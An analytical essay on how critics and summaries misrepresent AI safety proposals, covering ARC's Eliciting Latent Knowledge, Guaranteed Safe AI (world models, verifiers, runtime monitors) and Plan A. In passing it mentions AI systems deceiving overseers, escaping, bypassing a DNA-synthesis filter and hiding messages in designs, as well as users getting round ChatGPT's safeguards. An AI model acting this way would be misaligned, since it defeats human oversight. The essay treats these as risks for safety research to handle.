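The authors found the reply about slow reporters the least discouraging of these. They left open the possibility that a clever set of training examples could overcome it, but did not claim to have a solution. Much of the report concerns ontology identification, the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones when the two differ greatly. They did not know whether this problem made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

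### Soares's paraphrase and what ARC corrected

Soares described the plan as training a second system to detect deception in the first by decoding its thoughts. He objected, as he did to Vivek Hebbar's approach, that an AI's latest abilities might not have come from gradient descent. Developers might then be unable to correct bad behaviour quickly through training.

Soares also objected that the AI might develop new concepts faster than the reporter could learn to interpret them. He imagined a scientist scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientist can identify hunger instincts and much of how vision works, but the animals can't yet represent genetic fitness, so the scientist waits until they can before correcting their goals. Soares expected the reporter's abilities to "fall off a cliff" just as the AI's began to generalise. To keep up, the reporter would have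 to understand an alien mind, and he thought people might get that ability only from a system that had already taken the sharp left turn.

A commenter writing on ARC's behalf said Soares's description was not very accurate. ARC explicitly did not think anyone could rely on ELK to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, "because it might just not know". ARC was comfortable leaving much of the AI's thinking unexplained if it could get answers to a narrow set of questions that were enough to judge an action's consequences.

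The 2021 report supports this correction. Its questions about the vault concern facts in the outside world, and the authors contrast them with questions about whether the AI is lying. Their examples also show how narrow the questions are. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. The authors would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because a human has no better explanation that the machines would contradict. But if the machines make Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned in school.

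Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people stay safe and have time to become wiser, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. In a talk abstract in Gerlach's event listing, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano similarly expected that eliciting knowledge only in the most "straightforward" cases would go much of the way towards safe deployment.

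Soares had changed the question from what happened to the diamond to whether the AI is deceiving anyone. A critic who argued that an AI can't report a deception it doesn't know about would be attacking something ARC had already ruled out. Soares's two objections don't depend on this mistake, because the reporter has to keep track of the predictor no matter what people ask it.

The commenter added that ELK was an ingredient in outer alignment (giving an AI a training objective that captures what people want), not an attempt to deal with a sharp left turn. Soares's problem seemed to belong to inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective). If this division is right, Soares was criticising ELK for not solving a problem it wasn't meant to address.

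"Eliciting latent knowledge" treats learned optimisation, in which training produces a system that carries out its own search for ways to achieve goals, as one of the two key difficulties of ELK rather than a wholly separate problem. The report expresses distrust of research that assumes either difficulty is solved in order to work on the other. On its website, the Alignment Research Center says the report is about a problem it considers "central to alignment". Soares could reasonably ask what ELK offers if an AI develops goals of its own, since the report contains only "a rough hope" for handling that case, in an appendix.

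### Abilities that gradient descent did not produce

In his reply, Christiano explained how ARC hoped to keep the reporter up to date as the predictor changes. ARC usually considers one step of gradient descent at a time. Given a reporter R that is good for the predictor before the step, the task is to find a reporter R′ that is good for the slightly changed predictor after it. If this is always possible and training begins with a good reporter, then by induction it also ends with one.

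The argument has a gap if the predictor can learn between gradient descent updates. One commenter, who expected AI to develop differently, took Soares to be describing a system that thinks and learns for "a billion subjective seconds" between one update and the next. A sharp left turn could happen in that time, and a method that updates the reporter only when gradient descent updates the system would miss it.

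Christiano wrote that he often considers other places where capabilities might come from, and he listed four that could challenge ARC's basic plan. He regarded some as real problems but none as a deal-breaker. He also described how ARC tests proposed alignment methods against abilities that extend far beyond training. A system might have a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, reason through longer chains of valid deductions, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. ARC asks whether a method would still work in each case and adds any gap to its list of problems. The 2021 report had also mentioned predictors that learn new ways to learn or adopt ways of thinking from their surroundings.

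So it would be wrong to say that ARC forgot about other sources of ability, but Soares's objection still applies as a claim that ARC has no finished method for them. Christiano's main answer was that gradient descent should come first. He argued that it causes obvious problems that are the most likely to occur, saw no strong argument that the remaining problems are harder, and thought the two sets of problems would be similar. Those are good reasons to start there, but they don't show that a solution for gradient descent will cover the rest. How much this matters depends on how much of its dangerous ability an AI acquires by other means.

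### Concepts that outrun the reporter

Christiano thought Soares's objection about concepts amounted to saying "you might not be able to solve ELK", or else repeated the point about gradient descent. He was largely right, since ARC poses ELK as a problem partly because an AI's concepts may become very different from ours. Pointing this out doesn't reveal a flaw ARC missed.

The report itself contains a more exact version of the objection, in the round on complicated reporters. In its example, the predictor models the world in terms of basic physics, and someone asks how many people are in a room. The translator has to get from physical fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and people. If T is the complexity of this translation and H is the complexity of imitating human reasoning, a penalty on complexity selects the translator only while T is smaller than H. H stays the same as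 the predictor grows, because the human hasn't changed, but T can rise until it exceeds H. Eliciting Latent Knowledge admits that the physics example is unrealistic and that T can't grow forever in it, but suggests that other mismatches between human and AI concepts could have the same effect.

Soares also claims that the reporter will fail suddenly, just as the AI's abilities take off. Christiano asked him to explain concretely why. Christiano wanted to look at a particular computation an AI might perform, work out why it stays accurate in unfamiliar situations, and then ask whether the reporter would stay accurate too. When he did this himself, he found no major obstacle. He suggested that he and Soares might simply disagree about whether success in every case they could describe was useful evidence, with Soares expecting the cases nobody could describe to be far worse.

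Christiano also denied that the reporter is another AI decoding the predictor, except in a very loose sense of those words. Since the reporter shares the predictor's computation, it doesn't have to rediscover everything the predictor has worked out. This weakens Soares's claim that only an AI from beyond the sharp left turn could decode the predictor. But it doesn't show that translation takes little computing, and the authors' worry about T suggests that it may not. ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computing than training the predictor alone, so a translator that needed far more would fail by ARC's own standard.

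Soares was therefore wrong about what people would ask the reporter and probably wrong about how much intelligence it would need. He had good reason to doubt that the reporter would keep up, and ARC had not solved that problem. But "assumes it away" is a harsh description of researchers who had listed the difficulty and were looking for examples of it.

Christiano tried to find the crux by listing possible reasons for their disagreement. Soares might think one of Christiano's four sources of ability was much worse than it looked, or have another in mind. He might expect a kind of ability that nobody could yet write down. Or he might think that no single problem was fatal but that together they made success unlikely. The list helps because each possibility calls for a different answer. If Soares had another example in mind, he could name it and ARC could test it, but if he expected something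 nobody could yet describe, they would have to argue about what counts as evidence.

### Openly "uncharitable" summaries

John Wentworth then questioned Christiano's method. Christiano had recommended finding the hardest difficulties that researchers can state concretely, and working on those without assuming that they are the only ones. Wentworth wrote that he would "uncharitably summarize this" as assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not itself the hard part. He said that if it is the hard part, the method automatically fails. He asked whether this was wrong or he was missing something.

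Wentworth offered a second uncharitable summary and said he hoped Christiano would correct it if it was inaccurate. In this summary, Christiano barely changes his mind in response to evidence if nobody knows how to formalise it. Wentworth compared this to saying that we have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a phase 3 trial, the large trial at the end of testing, produces a statistically significant result.

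Christiano said these weren't great summaries, probably because of a misunderstanding about the word "concrete". He meant that researchers can discuss examples of a difficulty, explain why it defeats particular approaches, and say which part of a plan it would affect. They should revise their picture if they turn out to be wrong about that. He did not mean "formalized". The vault examples meet this standard, although Christiano and colleagues still rely on human judgment to decide what the predictor "knows".

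Wentworth called this a good reply and wrote, "I basically buy it." The vaccine comparison doesn't apply to Christiano's actual view, because asking for an example is much less demanding than asking for a clinical trial. Part of Wentworth's first objection still applies. Christiano accepted that ARC's method would have a problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no way to tell a concrete story about the failure. He had not found such an argument and said he was very interested in hearing one.

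Christiano also wrote his own caricature, in which a cryptographer notices that existing systems are vulnerable to an attacker who secretly sits between two people and intercepts their messages, and proposes a better way to distribute encryption keys. A sceptic replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that working on known attacks ignores the unknown ones. Christiano said the caricature was not "remotely fair" as a summary of Wentworth's view and was only meant to illustrate how the situation felt to ARC.

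Another commenter improved the argument Christiano gave the sceptic by adding an engineer who works on quantum computers. The cryptographer may have fixed every weakness that shows up in their model of an attacker, but the engineer is building something the model leaves out. The revised argument also partly supports Christiano, because once someone mentions quantum computers, the cryptographer has a specific threat to work on.

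In the same thread, Christiano gave a more serious account of what his critics would say about him. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky would say he was concrete about the parts that don't matter and pushed all the difficulty into the parts he was still vague about. This account is much closer to an attempt at the ideological Turing test than the cryptography dialogue is, and it is a better guide to what the critics believe.

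Wentworth's label was more useful than Soares's blanket warning because it applied to particular sentences, so Christiano knew which ones to check. Readers could also tell from the word "uncharitable" that Christiano's real view was probably more sensible than the summary. If Wentworth had written without the label that Christiano assumes the problem is easy to state, some readers would have taken this as fact.

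A label doesn't make a summary accurate, and people who repeat the summary may leave the label out. The label also does little good if the author never replies. Wentworth's summaries worked because he asked a real question and Christiano answered it.

### How others took up the problem

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Christiano later commented on Soares's post that ARC was writing algorithms meant to solve ELK using heuristic arguments, which are less strict than proofs, and looking for cases where the algorithms would do the wrong thing.

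Other researchers also built on the report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends ELK as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks they do better than people. The paper discusses ELK alongside methods that give human graders AI assistants or have AI systems debate in front of human judges. Christiano and colleagues had argued that such methods would leave ELK unsolved even if they had no other problems, because the predictor might still know things that the assistants could not practically teach people.

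In a short description of the problem on its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the research group EleutherAI says that there are no surefire ways to understand the beliefs of the models people train, so people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a model has and they lack. This is a fair introduction, but it leaves out ARC's restriction to narrow questions. A critic who had read only this might object that nobody will ever understand everything a powerful AI believes. ARC could agree and continue its work, because it only needs answers to narrow questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

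## Guaranteed Safe AI: proof of zero failures or a bound on the chance of harm

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for using a powerful AI system only where people can calculate a limit on the harm it might do. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody will be able to do this soon for the dangers that matter most. He quoted the researchers' papers at length, which Soares had mostly not done, but supporters of the approach still complained that he was attacking a promise of zero failures when the proposal offers a bound on the chance of harm.

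### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) begin by arguing that testers can find bad behaviour but can't show that they have found all of it. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, by giving positive evidence that the risk is below an agreed level.

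The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or a single output from it, against the specification and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to control the chlorine in its drinking water. The world model describes the pumps, the pipes and the chemistry, and the specification limits the chance that water leaving a plant contains a dangerous dose. Whenever the AI proposes new pump settings, the verifier uses the model to work out what could happen. The settings reach the pumps only if the risk stays within the limit, so nobody has to understand how the AI chose them. A monitor also compares the model's predictions with readings from the plant, and a simple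 backup controller takes over if the two diverge.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
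| Safety specification | Level 0: none | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Level 7: a complete account of everything humans might want |
| Verifier | Level 0: no quantitative guarantee | Level 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | Level 10: a bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has covered so far. At Level 9, it calculates an upper bound on the true chance of failure. A proof that the chance is zero is a special case of Level 9, and even that proof holds only relative to the world model.

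The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for all of them.

### Where the 0 per cent came from

Dickson wrote that the researchers' claims would be "much more reasonable" if they only wanted rough estimates of failure rates. He thought most of them wanted proofs that can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. As evidence, he quoted an earlier paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible".

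Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the position paper, so Dickson had some reason to treat the two papers as one programme. But a bound on the probability of harm satisfies the position paper's definition. Dickson himself quoted one of the paper's examples, in which an AI system checks that the risk from a DNA sequence stays "below a conservatively specified bound".

Agustín Martínez Suñe replied under the post that Dickson's description was neither accurate nor fair. He pointed out that a specification can include a permitted probability of harm. A verifier can also qualify without a formal proof, for instance if it calculates the probability by a method that approaches the right answer at a known rate. He cited the plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He added that the ambitious goal would be useful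 for assessing current methods even if its strongest version turned out to be impossible.

Dickson agreed that the position paper discusses probabilities a good deal, but he didn't think this helped it much. He argued that an adversary, such as an AI trying to escape or a terrorist trying to misuse a DNA machine, will look for any weakness. A guarantee that the machine will make a bioweapon only 1 per cent of the time is therefore not very interesting to him. He thought every result people were excited about would need certainty of 100 per cent "or very close to it", and he asked for a counterexample.

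This is a better objection than the original, but it drops the claim about zero failures. A one-in-a-million chance of failure is very close to certain success, and the definition allows a guarantee of that form. Dickson then made a mistake in the other direction by writing that even a Level 0 verifier technically counts as Guaranteed Safe AI. The definition requires a quantitative guarantee, and Level 0 provides none.

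He also suspected that a proof with 50 per cent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100 per cent, because either would require simulating large parts of the AI system and the physical world. If so, researchers would save very little work by trying to prove a bound on the chance of harm instead of zero failures.

### One in a million, given the world model

Suppose the water company's verifier guarantees that, given the world model, the chance of a dangerous chlorine dose at any one plant is below one in a million per year. The company runs 10,000 plants. If the model is right, the company should expect at most 0.01 accidents a year across all of them, or one a century.

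The company's proposed guarantee allows for an occasional accident, so the company could admit that failure is possible without changing the proof. A critic who says that nobody can prove an AI system will never fail is right, but this is not an objection to the proposal.

Another critic says that the world model may be wrong. This does carry over, because the guarantee depends on the model. Perhaps the engineers left out a kind of corrosion that makes valves stick. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that in this case each plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year. The overall chance for one plant is then:

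P(accident) = P(accident if the model is right) × P(right) + P(accident if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

This is at most 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001, which is roughly a hundred times the figure in the guarantee. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so a proof of zero failures relative to the same model would barely reduce it.

The accidents would also cluster if every plant used the same model. There would be a 99 per cent chance that accidents were as rare as the company promised, and a 1 per cent chance that about 100 plants had one in the same year. Dalrymple and colleagues see the reuse of specifications and verification methods as an advantage because it would make new systems cheaper to check. Reusing a world model would also save money, but it would repeat any mistake in the model.

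Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model can be wrong, and a footnote in their paper allows for this. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the AI adjusts the pumps once a minute and ε is one in a million. This lower bound is then about 99.86 per cent for a day (1,440 steps), but only about 59 per cent for a year (525,600 steps). The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. But to show by this calculation alone that the chance of harm is at most one in a million per year, ε would have to be about two in a trillion.

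Authorising the system for only a day at a time does not solve this by itself, because 99.86 per cent a day still compounds to 59 per cent over 365 days. Daily authorisation helps if the company uses each day's readings to correct the model before verifying the system again.

The monitor matters for the same reason. If it detects 99 out of 100 dangerous departures from the model in time for the backup to take over, the yearly risk in the earlier calculation falls to about two in a million. The company would need separate evidence for that success rate, since it can't derive the rate from a model it is assuming to be wrong.

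### Which objections the reply accepted

Nora Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She helped coordinate the position paper but was not speaking for all its authors. She argued that the approach deserves serious investment but did not claim that it would definitely succeed.

Ammann gave a short summary of each objection and, for most of them, a quotation from a critic. She said she had done her best to do the critics justice and asked readers to tell her if she had misrepresented anyone. This layout is much better than a paraphrase alone because readers can compare her summary with the critic's words, but how fairly it represents the critic still depends on where she cuts the quotation. She quoted Dickson's claim about 0 per cent but left out his reason for caring about it, which was that even a 1 per cent chance of producing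 a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee. She also ended the quotation just before he introduced his evidence from Tegmark and Omohundro.

She replied that Dickson had set up a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, and listed the kinds of proof in between. Someone might prove that two subsystems will never run at the same time, or that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate of the risk approaches the right value as the computation continues.

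Ammann rejected several other objections as misreadings:

- Dickson had argued that researchers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as a complete map of a human body. Ammann answered that a model can leave many quantities uncertain. It might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact.
- Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, had argued that even a small AI model contains far too many numbers for current tools to verify. Ammann largely agreed, but she said the proposal makes guarantees about the formal world model and doesn't try to verify a large AI model's internal numbers.
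- Some critics thought the approach was supposed to give AI systems good intentions. She said it is meant to contain a powerful AI and get useful work out of it safely, whatever its intentions are.

She accepted the main point about world models: "Yes, GSAI guarantees are about a model of the world." She proposed making the model conservative, so that it allows for everything that might happen and perhaps for some things that won't. Engineers would then risk rejecting safe actions but would not approve dangerous ones. As an example of how much a model can leave out, she described a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers replaced the complicated contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most people. She admitted that nobody had proved a limit on the error of this simplification, so the robot shows that a rough model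 can be useful, but not that anyone can guarantee its accuracy.

Ammann also accepted that how far ahead anyone can verify a system is an open question. She described a design that needs to look only two steps ahead. The verifier confirms that the backup controller could still return the system to safety after those steps, and if it can't confirm this, the backup takes over at once. This is a good answer to the complaint that short guarantees are useless, provided a safe backup exists. The water company could fall back on a fixed chlorine dose, but an AI that has already sent a persuasive message to a million people may have no such fallback.

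Hatfield-Dodds commented under Ammann's post that the claim to have conservative models that are also informative is "risible". A model of the water plant that allows for any amount of chlorine would never be wrong, but the verifier couldn't use it to approve anything. The more the engineers narrow the model to make it useful, the more likely they are to exclude something that happens. Dickson's suspicion about detail therefore comes down to whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to permit useful work. The answer could differ between a water plant and human psychology.

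### The DNA machine

The claim changes most clearly for machines that make DNA to order. In their earlier paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined an AI that would produce biological designs only if they were "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines that would run only with a proof of safety.

Dickson took this to mean predicting what a new virus would do to a human body, which he thought required simulating the body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that the idea needed something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

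Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences. The machine would only have to reject any sequence not on the list, in a way that a hostile AI couldn't bypass.

Neither objection applies to this version, since comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating a body. The proposal is sensible, and an engineer could start on it today. But it would guarantee much less than a machine that needs a proof of safety before it runs, and a critic could not have inferred it from the phrase "provably safe for humans". It also fits badly with the position paper, of which Omohundro is a core author. Dalrymple and colleagues' example in that paper is an automatic system for judging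 safety, in which the world model relates molecular structures to disease and an AI agent verifies the risk of a given sequence. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention the narrower aim of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

In another version, Ammann suggested that researchers could guarantee a virus can't infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and modelling whether the pair would let the virus in. Each comparison would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The check is conservative, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. This is a strong reply to Dickson's claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, but it doesn't cover all of the position paper's example, which also includes toxic chemicals that can harm people without any virus entering a cell.

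Critics and supporters were therefore discussing at least three different safeguards: a prediction of harm, a list of permitted sequences and a test for viral entry. An objection to one may not apply to another. Dickson did not invent the most demanding version, but he was wrong to treat it as the only one.

### When a correction is a retreat

Authors who say "we never claimed that" may be correcting a critic, or they may be dropping a claim they did make and making the critic look careless for having noticed it. To tell which, readers can compare that statement with what the authors published before the criticism.

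Martínez Suñe's correction about probability is genuine, because the position paper came out before Dickson's post and already included bounds on the chance of harm in its central definition.

The proposal's scope is harder to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues define the AI safety problem as making sure that AI systems, including those more intelligent than humans, don't act harmfully, and propose strategies "for solving this problem in general". Ammann wrote that the approach is not a "general panacea". She thought it best suited to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She did not consider it promising for chatbots. She also limited it to AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation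 alone.

Some of this was already in the position paper, which discusses how hard it would be to specify what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot and recommends combining several safety methods. But its examples include a household robot that must not harm the people around it and an AI system that gives medical advice, both of which depend heavily on individual people. Ammann's version is therefore narrower than the one Dickson criticised, and Dickson was right to doubt that researchers could guarantee a chatbot would never misinform anyone.

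Authors should narrow a proposal when the criticism of it is good. But they shouldn't call the change a clarification, because then the critic gets no credit and readers may go on believing the original claim. Ammann did well to set out what the approach could not do and to call many of the critics' reservations "pretty reasonable". She could also have listed which of the position paper's examples she no longer considered promising.

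A critic should also be careful about accusing anyone of retreating, because a proposal with 17 authors may never have had a single agreed version. Ammann may have had the narrower scope in mind all along. If so, nobody retreated, but the position paper was still a poor guide to what she would defend.

### What the name promises

Hatfield-Dodds had more standing than most critics to object to the claims, because he attended the workshop where researchers drafted the position paper and is thanked in its acknowledgements. In his talk he said that he likes formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and wants it to be one method among several, but that many papers on the subject claim too much. He argued that a world model and a verifier only move the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers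 to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

In his comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that advocates restrict the approach to closed and well-understood fields when discussing its feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He admitted that these arguments often come from different people. Even so, a funder needs to know whether one version of the proposal is both feasible and important. The water company's controller may be feasible, but it does nothing to stop an AI that threatens people in some other way.

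Ammann answers that many narrow applications would together be significant. Verified software and hardware could protect power grids, water supplies and transport from hostile AI systems as well as human attackers. Researchers have already built a fully verified microkernel, the core of an operating system, although it took a great deal of labour. This is a good case that the narrow version is important as a defence against AI systems, but most of those systems would themselves come with no guarantee.

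Hatfield-Dodds also approved of monitoring a system while it runs, but he called this "entirely pointless" for anyone who thinks they already have a guarantee. He is mistaken about the guarantee defined in the proposal, which holds only if the model is right, because monitoring is a way to find signs that the model is wrong. He would be right about an unconditional guarantee, which is what most people would expect from the words "Guaranteed Safe".

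Even some supporters dislike the name. One person who works on the approach thought of it as a few imperfect layers of protection among many, and said that if others agreed, "guaranteed-safe" was a misnomer. In another exchange, a supporter suggested training could discourage a malicious AI from hiding messages in its engineering designs, and wanted to fund an experiment to test this. A sceptic approved of the experiment but thought a better label would be "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

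A title invites oversimplification when it omits a condition that readers would rely on, though authors aren't responsible for everyone who reads no further. "Guaranteed Safe AI" names a result and omits the world model on which the result depends, whereas "Eliciting latent knowledge" names a task, which nobody would take as a claim of success. Computer scientists may supply the missing condition themselves, because they are used to guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions. Regulators and the public are less likely to, and Dalrymple and colleagues want both to help decide which risks are acceptable. A name such as "AI with calculated risk limits" would be duller but would mislead fewer of them.

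This doesn't excuse a critic who has read the definition and still says the position paper promises zero failures. The critic can object to the name separately, by quoting the definition and showing that the name implies more. That objection holds however modest the definition is, and it gets stronger each time the authors weaken the guarantee to answer somebody else.

### Safeguarded AI and the missing demonstration

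Early in 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but don't deliver. He said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet, but that no amount of detail in papers or posts would persuade him. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old. ARIA and others were funding many projects, and several researchers planned to settle the concepts first and wait for better AI tools. For example, one part of Safeguarded AI was paying researchers to develop a modelling language that can express the kinds of uncertainty Ammann had described.

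Some of those tools have improved quickly. Ammann reported that automated provers went from solving 26 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark, to 63 per cent within a year, and the AI systems of 2026 are much better at mathematics than the ones she described. This progress mainly helps the verifier. Dickson had already agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected the greatest difficulties to come earlier, in building the world model and writing the specification.

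Ammann hoped that AI assistants would speed up that work as well, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases that people had missed. She wanted people to keep checking the results, because an AI that wrote the whole model could make errors or even deceive them. How much Safeguarded AI gains from the progress up to 2026 therefore depends on whether people can check world models as fast as AI systems help write them. To answer Hatfield-Dodds, a demonstration would have to include a record of how often the real system departed from its model, which a proof alone can't provide.

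## Summaries taken from headlines, citations and language models

Dickson had read the Guaranteed Safe AI papers and quoted them at length, but many people who judge a proposal have read only a secondhand account of it, such as a headline, a sentence in another paper or a chatbot's answer. If that account leaves out a condition, they can't tell from it that the proposal included one.

The reception of Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, is a well-documented example of how summaries can distort a text. Plan A is a policy plan for slowing AI development, so most of the distortion came from reducing a very long text to a few sentences rather than from technical misreading.

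### What Plan A contains

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything). The race ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the group's *AI 2040*, humanity instead delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accepts "mutually assured compute destruction". Under that arrangement, either the United States or China could halt the chips that AI depends on.

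Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China. Neither country trusts the other, so they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can audit. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the early 2030s, companies quickly train more capable systems, under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to align smarter ones.

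Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't call for a longer slowdown. Arms control agreements tend to break down, some within a few years. A country that had hidden the other 1.5 per cent of chips might build a superintelligence after a little more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people could eventually train dangerous systems on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Speed is therefore part of how the plan is supposed to work. Someone who hears only that the plan calls for a slowdown can't tell why it isn't longer.

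In the post announcing the scenario, the AI Futures Project called it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and warned that summaries "don't really do it justice", because the point was to work things out in detail. A reader disagreed in *Executive summary*, a post on the blog hardlyworking1, arguing that many people who ought to know about the plan would never get through so long a text, and wrote a summary for them. The reader has the better argument, because people were going to summarise the plan anyway and a careful summary is better than a headline.

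### What the summaries kept

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected the same thing. On thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he wrote that most people who interact with the plan will not read it, and will condense it into "a few key sentences". He listed the five points he thought people would mostly discuss, starting with the most prominent:

1. We should slow down AI development.
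2. To do that, we should make a deal with China.
3. We should monitor the world's major sources of computing power.
4. We should use mutually assured compute destruction.
5. Everything will still happen very fast, with superintelligence by 2040 and vast economic growth before then.

This list leaves out two of the four items in the plan's own one-sentence summary: public research, and letting other companies catch up. Both are important. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, described verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan, and thought even a partial version with those two features would help a lot. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who didn't agree with everything in the plan, particularly liked its push to share information and spread the technology widely. If Mowshowitz is right about what people will discuss, most of them will argue about a slowdown without knowing about the part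 that is meant to stop a few companies from controlling AI.

Some journalists did better than he expected. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan's prescription as "slow everything down" in its opening sentence, but later mentioned greater transparency, spreading power across more companies and countries, and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, from the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, made clear that the plan is a recommendation. It listed buying time, research transparency and wide diffusion of AI among the plan's principles, then described each stage in order.

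Mowshowitz called the opening of the Axios story "not technically wrong", but saw that readers could easily misinterpret it as describing a proposal to give up economic growth for safety. ITmedia reports that in the plan's scenario, the economy is growing by about 100 per cent a year in 2035, with AI and robots doing most of the work. A critic who says "this plan would condemn us to stagnation" is therefore objecting to the headline rather than the plan. A critic could still argue that the growth forecast is wrong and that the restrictions would cost more than expected. Mowshowitz thinks the plan's economic projections are too optimistic, although he doubts that this changes the recommendations much.

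A column in Semafor understated how long the plan would last. It mentioned the enormous growth, but described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research lasting "a couple of years". According to ITmedia, the scenario has companies stop developing new models in 2029, resume under the new rules, and then stay below a fixed ceiling from 2035 to 2039. Research continues throughout. A critic who relied on Semafor might object that two years is far too short to solve alignment, which may be true, but the plan calls for about ten.

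The Hungarian news site Qubit ran the headline *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), which means "Canaan, the end of the world or total dictatorship?", and added that someone had written five possible scenarios for how the AI revolution will go. The original text describes five plans that governments could choose. One is the coordinated slowdown its authors recommend. In the others, the United States sabotages its rivals, uses its lead to work on safety, races ahead, or joins a complete shutdown. The headline makes these plans sound like forecasts, though the article itself reports that the authors do not intend a prophecy.

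A short summary can be accurate. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, by reducing his argument to a few points, but they still told readers that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Saying so takes only a few words, and leaving it out changes how a reader understands the rest of the summary.

### The date in the title

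Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts of the plan, recommended removing all the dates. He thought the details were the valuable part, but that people would mainly focus on 2040.

This happened to at least one reader. In *The Good News*, Twyman describes his dread after reading *AI 2027* and his relief on finding that the decisive moment had moved from 2027 to 2040, "a grand total change of thirteen years". But the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, so only three of those thirteen years come from a changed forecast. The other ten are the delay that the plan is supposed to achieve, and they are good news only if governments carry it out.

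Mowshowitz rejected Ngo's advice, as he had rejected similar advice about *AI 2027*. He argued that this kind of story needs dates to be told properly, and that if the authors had removed them, critics would have begun by mocking the omission. Some people will always stop at the headline or fixate on the date, but he thought most of them would never have engaged with the content, and that the date might even draw some of them in.

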